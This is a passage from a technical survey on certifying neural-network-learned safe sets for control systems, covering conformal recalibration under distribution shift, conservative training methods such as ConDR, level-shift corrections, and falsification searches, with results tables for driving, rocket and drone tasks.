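Reweighting can't correct for a change in the outcomes themselves. If the same inputs are as common as before but lead to different results, every density ratio is 1, so reweighting has no effect. In the same study, new labels restored precision to 0.913 after a 5% change of this kind, but the share of answered requests roughly halved. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered no requests. The equivalent for a safe set is a vehicle whose dynamics have changed, so that a previously safe state is now unsafe.

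Robust methods choose a threshold that works for every distribution within a stated distance of the tested one, so they don't need the exact operating distribution. The bound c · ε is an example, since it holds for any operating density that never exceeds c times the sampling density. Another common distance is total variation, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If it is at most d, the failure rate in operation is at most ε + d. A total variation of 0.001 raises a bound of 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³. For a system that uses a thousandth of the tested volume, d is 0.999, so the bound is too large to be useful.

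Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, apply a robust method to shifts that the controller itself causes. In their example, a car plans its path around a pedestrian who reacts to the car. The planner keeps a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path, but the right radius depends on the car's plan, and the plan depends on the radius. Their method works in episodes:

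1. Begin with a plan that uses a generous radius, such as 2 m, known to be large enough.
2. Carry out the plan several times and record how far the pedestrian strays from the prediction.
3. Calculate a conformal threshold from these distances.
4. Bound how much a change of plan could alter the pedestrian's path, and add this amount to the threshold to get the radius for the next plan.

This keeps the guarantee valid in each episode, even as the plan changes. The fourth step relies on known limits to how strongly the pedestrian's motion can respond to the car's, and a finite set of recordings can't establish them on its own. The method also uses the simple correction √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), which must be smaller than the permitted error rate. With β = 0.01, a permitted error rate of 5% requires at least 922 runs per episode, and a rate of 10⁻⁴ would require about 230 million.

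### Ensembles of safety filters

Tabbara combines a calibrated filter with a second test on the complete system. The filter uses q̂, a conformal bound on how much Ṽ exceeds the learned policy's actual return, and lets the ordinary controller act only if Ṽ − q̂ is positive at the next state.

The test case is a ten-variable driving task in which a car has to overtake one vehicle while another approaches in the opposite lane. Tabbara trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and calibrated each on 10,000 states with α = 0.06. The ordinary controller did nothing to avoid the other vehicles and failed in 23 of 50 runs.

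| Filter | q̂ | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five, choosing a network at every step | – | 4% |
| All five, keeping the first choice until the danger has passed | – | 6% |

Network 2 had the largest safety margin and by far the most violations. Tabbara attributes this to distribution shift. During training, the filter switched at Ṽ = 0, so the learned policy was trained mostly on states where danger was close. With a large q̂, the filter switches much earlier, and the policy has to act in states it rarely encountered in training. For the same reason, lowering α did not reliably reduce violations, although 50 runs are also too few to show a steady trend.

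The calibration guarantee is also limited to one state at a time, but a run has up to 200 steps. With an error rate of 6% per step, the bound could be wrong at an average of 12 steps in a full-length run, and an error at just one of them could make the run unsafe.

The ensemble lets the ordinary controller act as long as at least one network's lower bound is positive. Otherwise, it uses the policy of the network with the highest bound. It did almost as well as the best single network, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which network will be best. But choosing the highest of five bounds favours networks whose bounds happen to be too high. Each bound is wrong with probability up to 6%, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. The measured differences are also small, and two violations in 50 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence,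 with a true rate of up to 12%.

The second stage addresses the shift by testing the finished filter on full runs that start from the states expected in deployment. Tabbara summarises the result with the Beta distribution that Lin and Bansal used, but the binomial bound can also be computed directly from the number of failed runs. This guarantee covers the system that will actually operate, but it no longer holds if the tester then changes α or a network.

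### Adjusting the threshold at run time

A filter can also recalibrate while it operates. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the network's prediction at each step with an updated value, calculated one step later from the current safety margin and the learned value of the new state. If the prediction was too high by more than the current threshold, the step counts as an error. The filter sets its next threshold to the (1 − α_t) quantile of all past excesses, where the working error rate α_t follows the rule

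α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target rate, λ the step size, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the values in their first experiment, an error lowers α_t by 0.04 and a correct step raises it by 0.01, so four correct steps offset one error. If errors occur on more than one step in five, α_t keeps falling and the threshold rises. Once α_t is below zero, the threshold is infinite, the learned safe policy takes over, and no error can occur until α_t recovers.

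Because of this stop, the average error rate over T steps can exceed α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (λT),

where α₁ is the starting value of α_t. With α₁ = 0.2, the excess after 1,000 steps is at most 1.7 percentage points. The bound holds for any sequence of states, however the distribution shifts, because it follows from the update rule alone.

The guarantee limits a long-run average. Deglurkar and colleagues compare guarantees of this type to regret bounds, which limit the total loss from mistakes over a run. At a target of 20%, a run of 1,000 steps may contain 200 errors, and many of them could occur in a row as the vehicle approaches an obstacle. Small targets are meaningful only over long runs, because with λ = 0.05 the excess term takes about 210,000 steps to fall to 10⁻⁴.

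The errors measure whether the network's value at one step is consistent with the updated value at the next. If the network is equally overconfident at both steps, the filter registers no error until the obstacle is close enough to reduce the measured margin. Huriot and colleagues call their result a soft guarantee and don't claim that the learned safe policy is itself safe.

The first experiment used a simulated car that observes its surroundings through overhead images. Training kept the speed constant, while some tests randomly changed the speed, the steering or both. The measure was the number of steps, in a run of about 600, at which the learned value was below a small positive threshold. Under the training conditions, a filter with a fixed threshold averaged 1.2 such steps per run and the adaptive filter averaged none. The averages were 4.8 and 1.7 with random steering, and 3.4 and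 2.4 with random speed and steering.

The difference was larger in a second task, in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals among obstacles. With the fixed threshold, the learned value was negative on 140 of 1,000 steps. The adaptive filter reduced this to 54 with a target of 0.5 and to 20 with a target of 0.1. At the lower target, the car reached 0.80 goals per run, compared with 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 5.92 with no filter. The step counts use the same learned value that controls the filter, so they are only indirect evidence about collisions.

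## How much of the safe set is lost to the correction, and how can more be kept?

A level shift removes every state whose learned value is no higher than the highest learned value among the failing states in the sample. It removed 26% of the claimed set for the three cars, and it kept only 4% of the sampled states for a DeepReach network in a large room. Many of the removed states are truly safe. Some researchers have tried to keep more of them by improving the correction after training, and others by training the network so that its errors are conservative and need little correction.

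### One error sets the cut everywhere

Lin and Bansal's undertrained network for a single car needed a shift of 0.37, probably because of errors at headings near 180 degrees. Suppose that at all other headings the failing states had learned values below 0.02. A shift of 0.02 would be enough there, but the uniform correction applies 0.37 at every heading. Where Ṽ rises by 1 per metre from the disc, the boundary at those other headings then moves by 37 cm instead of 2 cm.

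Additional obstacles increase the loss for two reasons. Each one is another place where the network can make a large error, so the highest failing value tends to rise. The shift also removes a strip of states around every obstacle, including those where the network was accurate. Three cars form three pairs that can collide, and an error about one pair removes safe states around all three. The 26% loss may therefore reflect the number of pairs as well as the lower accuracy that Lin and Bansal suspect.

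### Separate corrections by predicted error

A tester can divide the state space into regions and run the sampling loop in each one, so that a large error affects only its own region. The regions should separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and in high dimensions nobody knows in advance where those are. Lin and Bansal let a second network find them:

1. Simulate π̃ from a million random states and record the worst margin J for each.
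2. Train a small network to predict J from the state, which took about an hour.
3. Divide the states into ten bins according to the predicted J.
4. Run the sampling loop separately in each bin, which gives ten levels δ.

On the undertrained network, this increased the volume of the corrected set by 35%. Most of the gain came at headings where the original network was almost right.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the second network's accuracy. If the failure rate in each bin is at most ε, so is the rate in the whole set, and by the union bound the bounds for all ten bins hold together with confidence 1 − 10β. If the network's predictions were useless, each bin would contain a similar mixture of good and bad states, and all ten shifts would be about equally large. The tester would then gain nothing from the bins, but the bound would still be valid. Using ten bins does require more simulation,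 about 757,000 rollouts for a full round at 75,683 per bin.

Lin and Bansal got the 35% from a network they had deliberately made less accurate, with errors concentrated in one range of headings. With a well-trained network, there is less of the safe set to recover, and the errors may be harder to predict. Lin and Bansal did not test the method on the three cars.

### Retraining on rollout costs

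The ten bins use predicted rollout margins only coarsely. Lin and Bansal later replaced the learned value with such a prediction. The claimed set depends only on how the network ranks states, since the tester chooses the level afterwards. Ranking by J is ideal because it puts every state from which π̃ fails below every state from which it succeeds.

They start from the trained Ṽ and continue training it on simulated pairs (xᵢ, J(xᵢ)) to obtain a new function J̃. The loss is

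(1/n) Σ wᵢ ( J̃(xᵢ) − J(xᵢ) )²,

where wᵢ is 1 if J̃ is too high and 0.001 if it is too low. To see the effect, take two neighbouring states that the network cannot tell apart, with J = 0.2 and J = −0.1. With equal weights the best common prediction is 0.05, which puts the failing state above zero. With the unequal weights it is −0.0997, almost exactly the value of the failing state. The network gives up one safe state, but the failing state no longer forces a high cut on all the others.

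During training, Lin and Bansal save several versions of the network and keep the one that requires the smallest level shift, max{ J̃(x) : J(x) ≤ 0 }, on a separate validation sample. The selected version's shift is small partly by luck, so the final bound needs new rollouts. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) describes the same selection bias in conformal prediction, where choosing and calibrating a model on the same data reduces coverage.

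Lin and Bansal compared the volumes that they could certify at ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶:

| System | Original Ṽ | Retrained J̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars, nine variables | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing, six variables | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

For the cars, the largest visible change is in states where the third car is between the other two. The 2.3% gain is small compared with the gain from tolerating some failures, which raised the same set's volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

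For the rocket, the safe set grew by almost 10%, mainly in one corner of the state space. Trajectories that start there leave the network's training region before reaching the landing zone, so training had no reliable values to pass back to their starting states. In rollouts from those states, the policy still landed the rocket.

In the third task, the rocket must also avoid tall no-go zones beside the landing area. No level of the original Ṽ met the target, although the policy worked from at least 19% of the volume. A learned value function can therefore rank states so badly that no shift helps, even when the policy derived from it is useful.

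The retrained function J̃ predicts the results of the original policy π̃, so the system needs both networks. It uses J̃ to decide which states to claim as safe and Ṽ to steer. Steering by the slope of J̃ would follow a different policy that the rollouts did not test. The method also can't recover a safe state from which π̃ fails. In the large room where DeepReach's policy collided from 13% of the claimed states, a perfect J̃ would exclude those states, although most of them are truly safe.

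### Choosing where to simulate

Most random rollouts used for retraining start from states that the network already classifies correctly. An alternative is to simulate only where an error seems likely and refit the set after each result. The set then depends on the samples in a complicated way, so the bounds for a fixed set or a single level no longer apply.

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give a bound for this kind of fitting. Their procedure works with any learning algorithm:

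1. Collect N labelled examples and start with an initial model and an empty training list.
2. Among the examples not on the list, find the one that violates the requirement most.
3. If there is no violation, stop.
4. Otherwise add that example to the list, retrain the model on the list, and return to step 2.

If the list ends with q examples, the other N − q have acted as a test that the final model passed. The more examples the model needed, the weaker the test. With confidence 1 − β, a new example violates the requirement with probability at most the ε that solves

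(β/N) Σ from m = q to N − 1 of [ C(m, q) / C(N, q) ] (1 − ε)^−(N−m) = 1.

With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁴, ε is about 1.2% if the list stays empty, 3.2% if it has ten examples and 6.2% if it has thirty. No data has to be held back for a separate test.

For a safe set, however, labelling each example requires a rollout, and the procedure needs labels for all N. Deglurkar and colleagues therefore adapted it into Approximate Pick-to-Learn. They draw a large pool of states but run rollouts only from the ones they pick. For most of the pool, they therefore don't know the true error e(x), which is 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. They replace it with a guess a(x), usually one that is high near the boundary of the claimed set.

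The method corrects the guess a(x) with a separate calibration set C of simulated states. Each state in C has the score |e − a|/μ, where μ is a scale factor, and λ is the (1 − α) quantile of these scores. The corrected guess is ê(x) = a(x) + λμ(x). In each round, the method simulates the pool state with the highest ê, refits the model and recalculates λ from the same set C. It stops when ê is below 0.3 everywhere in the pool.

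The proof does not support the theorem's claim that, with probability 1 − α over C and 1 − β over the pool, the misclassification rate is at most the ε from the formula. It applies conformal prediction to each round's model as if that model were independent of C. But λ helps determine which state the method picks next and when it stops, so the later models depend on C.

In *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the worst-case effect of such reuse in a related multi-stage problem. If the designer refits the scores using earlier calibration cases, each reused case can take away one place in the ranking. If all the calibration cases are reused, no finite threshold is valid in the worst case. Using fresh calibration cases at every stage restores the guarantee.

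In Deglurkar and colleagues' experiments, the dependence is milder. They set μ = 0.1a, so ê equals (1 + 0.1λ)a, and the state with the highest a also has the highest ê whatever λ is. The calibration set therefore affects only which round the method stops in. A union bound over the 70 allowed rounds would account for this dependence, but each round would need an error rate of α/70, which requires at least 1,399 calibration states when α = 0.05.

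The proof has another gap, which fresh calibration states would not close. Conformal prediction allows a share α of new states to have an error above ê, but the proof assumes that, for most calibration sets, no state does. If the model misclassifies 4% of the states and α is 0.05, it will usually pass calibration. The method then stops after about 37 picks, when the guess a, which shrinks by 5% per round, has become small enough. The number of picks doesn't depend on the size of the pool, and states can be added to the pool without simulating them. A pool of a million states would give ε ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵ for a model that is wrong 4% of the time.

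The rollouts in C support an error rate of roughly α, which was 5% to 15% in the experiments, but the reported bounds were 1.2% to 2.2%. A tester can get a valid bound by testing the final set with new rollouts after the method finishes. At β = 10⁻⁴, 456 rollouts with no failures give an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate.

The method may still produce better sets because it can change the shape of the set, whereas a level shift can only choose among the existing level sets. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for interpolating between observed values, and starts from the learned value function. Deglurkar and colleagues tested it on slices of the 12-dimensional drone race in which two, three or four variables could vary. It needed fewer rollouts than every version of Lin and Bansal's methods except the one with the smallest sample, which left out more of the safe states. Picking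 states near the boundary took about as many rollouts as picking them at random but gave lower error rates. The comparison excludes runs that had not finished after 70 rounds, and nobody has reported results for all 12 variables at once.

### Training for errors on the safe side

Each of these corrections starts from a network whose training treats errors in both directions alike. If training could keep Ṽ below V, the claimed set would contain no false-safe states and would need no correction. Two conditions are enough for this. Let

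r(x, t) = ∂Ṽ/∂t + max over u of ∇Ṽ(x, t) · f(x, u),

which is the rate at which Ṽ changes along a trajectory steered by π̃. A smooth function Ṽ is a *subsolution* if

- Ṽ(x, t) ≤ l(x) everywhere, and
- r(x, t) ≥ 0 wherever Ṽ(x, t) > 0.

The true V satisfies both conditions, and in addition at least one of the two must be an equality at every point. A subsolution doesn't have to meet that last requirement. The proof that its claimed set is safe follows one trajectory:

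1. Start at a state x with Ṽ(x, 0) > 0 and steer with π̃. Along the trajectory, Ṽ changes at the rate r.
2. As long as Ṽ is positive, r is not negative, so Ṽ cannot fall. It therefore stays at or above Ṽ(x, 0) until the end.
3. At every moment l ≥ Ṽ ≥ Ṽ(x, 0) > 0, so the trajectory never enters the failure set.

This proves that J(x) ≥ Ṽ(x, 0), a stronger result than V(x) > 0, so the learned policy itself succeeds from every claimed state. With exact dynamics and continuous steering, the sampling loop would find no failures in the set.

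Staying below V need not exclude much of the safe set. Jang and Xiao show that, without disturbances, subsolutions can come as close as desired to V at any safe state, so a sufficiently flexible network could in principle cover almost the whole safe set. In practice, training checks the second condition only at sampled points, so no trained network is known to be such a subsolution.

### ConDR's training objective

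Givens and colleagues build the first condition into the network. Their ConDR defines

Ṽ(x, t) = l(x) − (T − t) · ln(1 + exp n(x, t)),

where n is the network's raw output. The logarithm is always positive, so Ṽ cannot exceed l, and at time T the two are equal.

For the second condition they ask for r ≥ m, where m is a small positive margin, so that an error smaller than m still leaves r positive. The loss is the average over random states of

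max(0, m − r) + 1.2 · min( |r − m|, l − Ṽ ) + 0.15 · max(0, r − m).

The first term penalises only values of r below the margin m, so on its own it allows useless solutions. For the car that moves at 0.6 m/s, the function l − c(T − t) satisfies it for every c above 0.6 + m. With a horizon of one second and c = 10, that function classifies only states more than ten metres from the disc as safe. The second term prevents this by requiring either r to be close to m or Ṽ to be close to l. The third term discourages values of r far above m.

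The margin has a limited cost. Let V_m be the exact solution of the equation with the margin. Givens and colleagues prove that

V(x, t) − m(T − t) ≤ V_m(x, t) ≤ V(x, t).

The upper bound holds because V_m is a subsolution. For the lower bound, subtracting m(T − t) from V raises its rate of change over time by m and leaves its slope in space unchanged. The result therefore satisfies the stricter condition, so V_m must lie above it. Most of their experiments use m = 0.02 and T = 1, so V_m is at most 0.02 below V.

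ConDR made far fewer false-safe errors than DeepReach on both Air3D and Air6D, but its Air3D results varied widely between training runs. The average rate across its five Air3D networks was 0.09%. Four of them had no false-safe errors, so the fifth must have had a rate of about 0.45%, twice DeepReach's average. A user who trains only one network can't tell from the average whether it will make these errors.

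Removing parts of the method one at a time showed that the first condition matters most. With DeepReach's ordinary loss and only the built-in limit Ṽ ≤ l, the collision rate on Air3D fell from 4.6% to 1.9%. With ConDR's loss but without the limit, it rose to 9.0%. The full method had a 1.3% collision rate without the margin and no collisions with it.

A conservative network might owe its low error rate simply to a smaller claimed set. Givens and colleagues checked this by shifting the level of each network until at most 1% of the unsafe states remained in the claimed set. On these problems that is slightly less than one thousandth of the claimed set, close to the ε = 10⁻³ of Lin and Bansal's tests. The unsafe region then filled these shares of the sampled volume:

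| System | True tube | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 8.63% | 9.00% | 8.82% |
| Air6D | 7.36% | 7.60% | 7.63% |

At this level of safety, ConDR keeps only slightly more volume than a shifted DeepReach network on Air3D, and no more on Air6D. Its advantage is larger when a filter uses the networks. On Air3D, DeepReach and a variant trained with additional simulated trajectories needed a shift of at least 0.03 to avoid all collisions, and with that shift their filters intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR's did without one. Filters intervene at the boundary of the safe set, so a small difference in volume can have a large effect on how often they intervene.

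### Solutions that are wrong on a line

Training on the ordinary equation can also produce a function that is higher than V, even if the residual is zero at almost every point. "Almost every" allows exceptions on a set of zero volume, such as a line in a plane. Jang and Xiao prove that, when there is no disturbance, such a function is never lower than V if it also has the right values at time T and has no jumps or infinitely steep slopes.

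A simple example shows how this happens. An object approaches an endless straight wall at 1 m/s and can only slide sideways, at up to 1 m/s. Let y be its distance from the wall and x its position along it. It cannot stop, so with one second left the worst margin is V = y − 1. Now consider the function

W = y − min(1, |x|),

or y − min(τ, |x|) when τ seconds are left. Where |x| is less than τ, sliding towards x = 0 raises W at 1 per second and the approach to the wall lowers it at the same rate, so r = 0. Where |x| is greater than τ, W equals the true value. W never exceeds the current margin y, and it equals y when no time is left. It satisfies the whole equation except on a few lines where its slope changes abruptly.

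Yet W describes a wall with a gap at x = 0. An object half a metre away is certain to hit the wall within a second, but W is positive for every |x| below 0.5. The error appears only on the line x = 0, where sliding can't raise W and W falls at 1 per second. Randomly drawn training points almost never land on that line. A neural network with smooth activations would round off the ridge at x = 0, and the residual would be large only in a narrow strip.

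Givens and colleagues measured trained networks and found that DeepReach's value was at or below the true value at 66% of states on Air3D and 47% on Air6D, so its errors clearly fall on both sides. ConDR's value was at or below the true value at 96% of states on Air3D and 99% on Air6D.

The two results are compatible. The proposition applies to functions whose residual is exactly zero almost everywhere, while a trained network has a positive or negative residual almost everywhere. The proposition also excludes disturbances, but both pursuit problems include a hostile pursuer. It identifies a kind of error that more training on the same equation may not remove, but it doesn't predict the direction of a given network's errors.

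Jang and Xiao see the effect in DeepReach networks that they trained separately for single scenes, whose policies collided in up to 0.7% of rollouts. This evidence is doubtful because, after the two longer training runs, those networks had no false-safe states beyond the grid tolerance in any of the eight scenes. The collisions may therefore come from poor steering or from overestimates too small to detect on the grid.

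### One network for many obstacle layouts

DeepReach has to be retrained whenever the obstacles move. Jang and Xiao instead train one network for all obstacle layouts. That network has to cover many more situations, which makes rare errors more likely, so they combine subsolution training with a way to limit what the network has to learn.

The method caps the margin l at 0.2, which changes no signs and so leaves the safe set the same. A car with a speed of 0.6 and a horizon of one second travels at most 0.6, so a disc more than 0.8 away stays more than 0.2 away and cannot affect the capped value. The network therefore needs to read only the discs within 0.8 of the car, in coordinates relative to the car, and it can work in a scene of any size. It accepts up to six discs. If there are more, the program replaces pairs of discs with a larger disc that covers both, which can lower the value but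 not raise it.

The network produces four candidate values, each limited by a smoothed version of l in the same way as in ConDR, and returns the highest. The maximum of several subsolutions still satisfies the conditions, but their average may not. Suppose the car is in front of a disc, and one candidate rises when it turns left at full lock and another when it turns right at full lock. The two slopes cancel in the average, so steering has no effect on it, and r can become negative.

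Training maximises the average value subject to a penalty:

maximise the mean of Ṽ − ρ · the mean of max(0, 0.02 − r)².

The first part enlarges the claimed set, and the second keeps Ṽ below V. The program adjusts the weight ρ so that about 0.1% of sampled points have a negative r, or 0.01% for the quadrotor. The first half of training uses the ordinary equation to bring Ṽ close to V. A search for violations supplies additional training points.

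In a comparison on separate scenes, a network that used the ordinary equation throughout missed 0.69% of the true safe set and the final model missed 0.89%, so the conservative objective lost about 0.2% of the set. The ordinary network labeled some unsafe states as safe and collided in 0.14% of rollouts, while the final model had no false-safe states and no collisions. Of 18 networks that Jang and Xiao trained with the inequality, in different versions, 17 had no false-safe states and no collisions. Making the margin stricter, from 0.002 to 0.02, even enlarged the set labeled safe. The missed share fell from 2.35% to 0.89%, and the penalty weight settled at 123 instead of 8,650.

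### Recovery after the same level shift

An optimistic network errs toward labeling states as safe, so before correction it recovers more of the safe set but also includes unsafe states. To compare methods fairly, Jang and Xiao applied Lin and Bansal's sampling loop to every method, with ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, and measured recovery again. The table shows the share of the true safe set that each method recovered for a car among disc-shaped obstacles. ORN-CBF and OCR are networks that take the robot's observations of the obstacles as input, and HJRNO learns from grid solutions for whole scenes.

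| Method | One disc, before | One disc, after | 36 discs, before | 36 discs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HJRNO | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.995 | 0.194 |
| ORN-CBF | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.496 |
| PCR+ExactBC | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.944 | 0.656 |
| OCR | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.789 |
| Jang and Xiao | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Grid solution | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.952 |

With one disc, the shift reduces the share of the safe set that each method recovers by less than 4 percentage points. With 36 discs, ORN-CBF loses half of the safe set, although it had recovered almost all of it before the shift. Jang and Xiao's network has no measurable loss, and its share rises slightly because the measurements after the shift use fewer scenes. Even the grid solution loses 5%, because of its numerical errors near the boundary.

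The conditions favoured Jang and Xiao's network in some respects. They trained three of the other methods for less than half as long as their own. PCR+ExactBC also received only the six discs nearest to the starting position, and these six stayed fixed throughout the rollout. When Jang and Xiao updated the selection as the car moved, the method's recovery with 36 discs rose from 0.66 to 0.74.

If the obstacles are known in advance, training a network on the scene itself works at least as well as using Jang and Xiao's network. In scenes with discs, DeepReach networks trained for 48 minutes per scene recovered 0.995 of the safe set after the shift, compared with 0.994 for Jang and Xiao's network. In scenes with rectangular obstacles, the DeepReach networks recovered 0.988, compared with 0.929, because Jang and Xiao's network has to cover each rectangle with discs.

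Their advantage is also less consistent for the quadrotor with ten state variables. The true safe set is unknown there, so the comparison uses the share of all sampled states that remain in the claimed set after the shift:

| Rooms | PCR+ExactBC | Jang and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.915 | 0.891 |
| Dense | 0.609 | 0.502 |
| Large | 0.685 | 0.781 |

In the sparse and dense rooms, the ordinary training objective followed by a level shift keeps more states. The gap is widest in the dense rooms, where Jang and Xiao's network often has to merge spheres. In 59% of the windows there, the merged spheres were larger than any it was trained on, and the network left many safe states around them out of the learned set, which a level shift can't restore.

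Stricter training did help their own network. When they allowed 0.1% of training points to violate the inequality instead of 0.01%, the network classified slightly more states as safe in sparse rooms before the shift, but kept only 0.787 after it instead of 0.891. In dense rooms it kept 0.302 instead of 0.502. The few additional violations gave some failing states high learned values, so the uniform shift removed many safe states along with them.

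## What does adversarial search find that random sampling misses?

Adversarial search can easily find some failures that are too rare for a random sample to hit. Suppose the learned policy π̃ fails when started from one millionth of the claimed set. A batch of 75,683 random rollouts, the size that Lin and Bansal used, then contains no failure with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁷⁵⁶⁸³, or about 93%. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the tester needs about 3 million rollouts. But if the claimed set is a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and the failures form a ball, the ball still has a radius of 0.19. A rollout that starts just outside the ball may come close to a collision, and a search that keeps moving towards starting states with nearer collisions can end up inside it.

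*Falsification* is a deliberate search for a case that violates a safety claim. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish it from the related tasks of finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) classifies falsification and probability estimation as sampling-based methods, separate from the formal methods that can prove safety.

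### A score for near misses

For a learned safe set without disturbances, the task is to

minimise J(x) over all states x with Ṽ(x) > δ.

The search succeeds as soon as it finds a state with J(x) ≤ 0. This state is a *counterexample* to the claim that π̃ avoids failure from the whole claimed set. The state may still be safe, since a better policy might avoid failure from it. When Jang and Xiao simulated their car among eight discs, 2 of 48,000 rollouts collided, and both started from states that the grid solution marks as safe. A tester who finds a counterexample can try other controls from the same state before concluding that the claimed set wrongly includes it.

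A search needs more than a record of passes and failures, because almost every rollout passes and the record doesn't show which ones came close to failing. The usual remedy is a *robustness* score, which is positive if the rollout meets the requirement, negative if it violates it, and near zero if the outcome was close. For the requirement that the margin l stays positive, the score is J, the smallest l along the rollout.

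Requirements that combine several quantities are harder to score. Suppose a car's speed must stay below 120 and its engine speed below 4,750. The standard score is the smaller of the two margins. A run that comes within 20 of the first limit and 300 of the second scores 20, so the search pushes the car's speed toward its limit, even though the engine speed is proportionally closer to its own. Dividing each margin by the range of its variable helps, but Corso and colleagues point out that the tester may not know the ranges. The three-car example doesn't have this problem because all its margins are distances in metres. Its score does have kinks, because which two cars come closest, and when, can change abruptly with the starting state.

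### Ways to search

If the simulator and the policy are differentiable, the tester can compute the gradient of J by applying the chain rule through every simulation step up to the moment of the worst margin. The search moves the starting state a little in the direction that lowers J, returns it to the claimed set if it has left, and repeats. Each gradient takes only a few times as much computation as a plain rollout, regardless of the number of state variables.

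Policies that steer at full lock make these gradients less reliable. The derivative of the steering is zero except where it switches sides, so the computed gradient leaves out the effect of switching a moment earlier or later. J can also jump where a small change in the start sends the car around the other side of an obstacle. The methods that Corso and colleagues survey mostly treat the system as a black box and use only the scores, so they don't need gradients.

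Evolutionary algorithms simulate a population of starting states, favour those with low scores, and create new ones by combining the survivors and changing them at random. They come without a guarantee of finding the minimum, but they can cope with large search spaces. The *cross-entropy method* replaces the population with a probability distribution:

1. Draw a batch of states from the current distribution and simulate them.
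2. Keep the states with the lowest scores, typically between 1% and 20% of the batch.
3. Fit the distribution to those states and return to step 1.

A single bell-shaped distribution tends to settle on one group of failures, so the tester needs to start the search several times or use a mixture of distributions to find others.

*Bayesian optimisation* is meant for slow simulators. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of every untested state, with an uncertainty, and the next rollout starts where the score is likely to be low or the prediction is very uncertain. Gaussian processes become hard to use with many variables or many observations, so some versions use one model to choose a promising region and another to search within it. When rollouts are as fast as those of the three cars, fitting the model may take longer than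 running the rollouts it saves.

These methods can search over starting states alone. If gusts of wind can also disturb the system, the search must also cover sequences of gusts, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to choose the gusts one step at a time. The learning program receives the logarithm of each gust's probability as a reward, plus a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the most likely failure earns the highest total reward.

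For example, if the gusts are independent and normally distributed, a gust of z standard deviations lowers the total by z²/2. One gust of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5, and ten gusts of one standard deviation lower it by 5. If either would cause a crash, the program should learn to use the single strong gust. An opponent who ignores likelihood altogether is a different problem and requires a worst-case analysis.

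### How well the searches work

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools with uniform random search. Each tool had ten attempts to violate each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. In most benchmarks, the tools choose input signals such as throttle and brake.

The table shows results for a car with an automatic transmission when the inputs can change only at fixed times. CRLFal is a reinforcement learning tool that scores each step by how much it contributes to a violation. GLLMPro uses OpenAI's GPT-5 language model from August 2025 to propose inputs based on the requirement and the scores so far. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts and the average number of simulations they took.

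| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (31) | 10 of 10 (1) |
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 of 10 (19) | 10 of 10 (21) | 10 of 10 (1) |
| Third gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 seconds | 10 of 10 (1.5) | 10 of 10 (13) | 10 of 10 (1.7) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 of 10 (472) | 10 of 10 (53) | 9 of 10 (317) |

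The obvious way to exceed a speed of 120 is to hold the throttle open and stay off the brake. Random inputs rarely do this for long enough. The language model can propose this from the signal names, and its first proposal worked every time. Another tool, ATheNA, used an engineer-written score that rewarded high throttle and low braking, but it failed in all ten attempts.

Random search did as well as CRLFal on the engine speed requirement and better on the third gear requirement, because many inputs violate both. Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a definite advantage. For a learned safe set, directed search is therefore worth the effort mainly when a random sample finds few or no failures. The variable names are also less likely to indicate where the failures are, since the location of a network's errors depends on its training.

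### When the search finds nothing

One counterexample refutes the claim that π̃ succeeds from every state in a set. A search that finds none may have missed states where π̃ fails, so by itself it doesn't bound the failure rate.

Another competition benchmark has five cars in a row. One requirement is that the gap between the last two keeps returning to at least 8 and stays there for five seconds each time. Random search used all 1,500 simulations in each of its ten attempts and found no violation. Those 15,000 inputs were independent random draws, so at most 0.046% of inputs violate the requirement, with 99.9% confidence. CRLFal found a violation in eight of ten attempts, after 44 simulations on average, so violating inputs do exist, though they are rare.

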